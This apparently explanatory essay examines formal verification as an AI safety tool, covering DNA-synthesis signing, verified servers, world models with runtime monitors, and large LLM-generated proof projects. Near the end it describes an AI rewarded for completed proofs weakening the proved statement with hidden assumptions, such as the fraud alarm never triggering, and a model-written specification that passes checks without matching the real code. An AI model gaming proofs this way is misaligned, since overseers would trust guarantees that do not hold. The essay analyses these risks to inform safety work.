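Critics object that a proof about symbols doesn't rule out harm in the world. Engineers used formal tools to check part of the computer design that helped NASA's Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The check covered design errors, but it didn't guarantee that the rover would land safely or that no transistor would fail. Companies have spent years and large sums trying to make self-driving cars safe, but the cars don't come with a proof that they will never crash.

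Guarantees about biology are harder still. Guaranteeing that a DNA synthesis machine will never produce anything harmful seems to require a model of how any sequence might affect a human body. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another talk, compares this kind of demand to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and says that about 40% of the RNA in humans is still unknown.

Supporters reply that the machine doesn't need a model of the body. It could refuse to make any sequence without a digital signature from an approved authority, and engineers could prove that it enforces this rule. The rule is another case of deny by default, and it makes the machine much easier to verify because a program can check the atom "signed" but not "harmless". However, the authority still has to decide which sequences are harmless, and the proof doesn't cover the authority's mistakes.

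An agent could also send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server. To prove that it never does this, engineers would need a model of the server that includes the bug. Supporters would rather verify the server, so that no series of requests can make it misbehave, whoever sends them. This is a good answer for servers that somebody has verified, and it fits ARIA's new emphasis on cybersecurity. Verification can't protect people in the same way, because nobody can prove that a customer will never be fooled by a misleading message.

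Others hope that AI systems can learn the missing models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that improve a predictive model as they gain experience and build a simpler symbolic version for a verifier to analyze. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error introduced by such simplification. But a model can predict well on average and still be wrong in the rare situations that matter for safety. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a world model is safe. An error in what the model observes or remembers can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model updates. Ammann's plan therefore includes monitors that check whether new observations still fit the model, and backup controllers for some systems.

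A correct proof may not apply to the program that is actually running. A customer who uses an agent over the internet can't see whether the company's server is running the program that the proof covers. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems and suggests adapting methods from cryptography and supply-chain security.

The two sides agree on more than the titles of their talks suggest. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to develop verified software, but argues that this cannot replace other work on AI safety. The two sides still disagree about whether narrow properties that engineers can prove, such as "prints only signed sequences", together provide enough protection against a very capable AI, and no existing proof settles the question.

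### What cheaper proofs change

Until recently, a large verification project took years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines and show that the programs won't crash on any input of up to 64 MB, which covers more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs. These proofs are consistent with Rice's theorem because each is about one particular program.

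Unlike the payments company, the project had existing *fuzzing* tests that it could turn into specifications. These tests feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. "No memory errors" means much the same thing for every library, so nobody had to work out a new goal for each one. In another part of the project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows its published standard, but no published standard exists for treating customers honestly.

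Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, argue that the main difficulty has moved from finding proofs to writing specifications and models. They describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent. Claude's model passed every check, but it was essentially the one from the original paper on that consistency method and had little to do with Etcd's code. Across frontier models, such specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real program. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the field but also warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

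Proofs are also harder to fake than test results. Dalrymple notes in the ARIA interview that an AI can't satisfy a proof checker by handling only the test cases, because the proof has to cover every case. But an AI rewarded for completed proofs can weaken the statement it has to prove, as Tolmach and Klaus point out. It might add the assumption that the fraud alarm never comes on. Rule 1 then follows for any agent, and the checker will correctly accept the proof. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, so part of the ARIA programme develops tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

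When the payments company adds the tool for prepaid cards, an AI prover may be able to verify the new version of the agent within hours. But if the specification still covers only transfers, the proof of Rule 1 will succeed even though the agent can issue a $4,000 card while the alarm is on.
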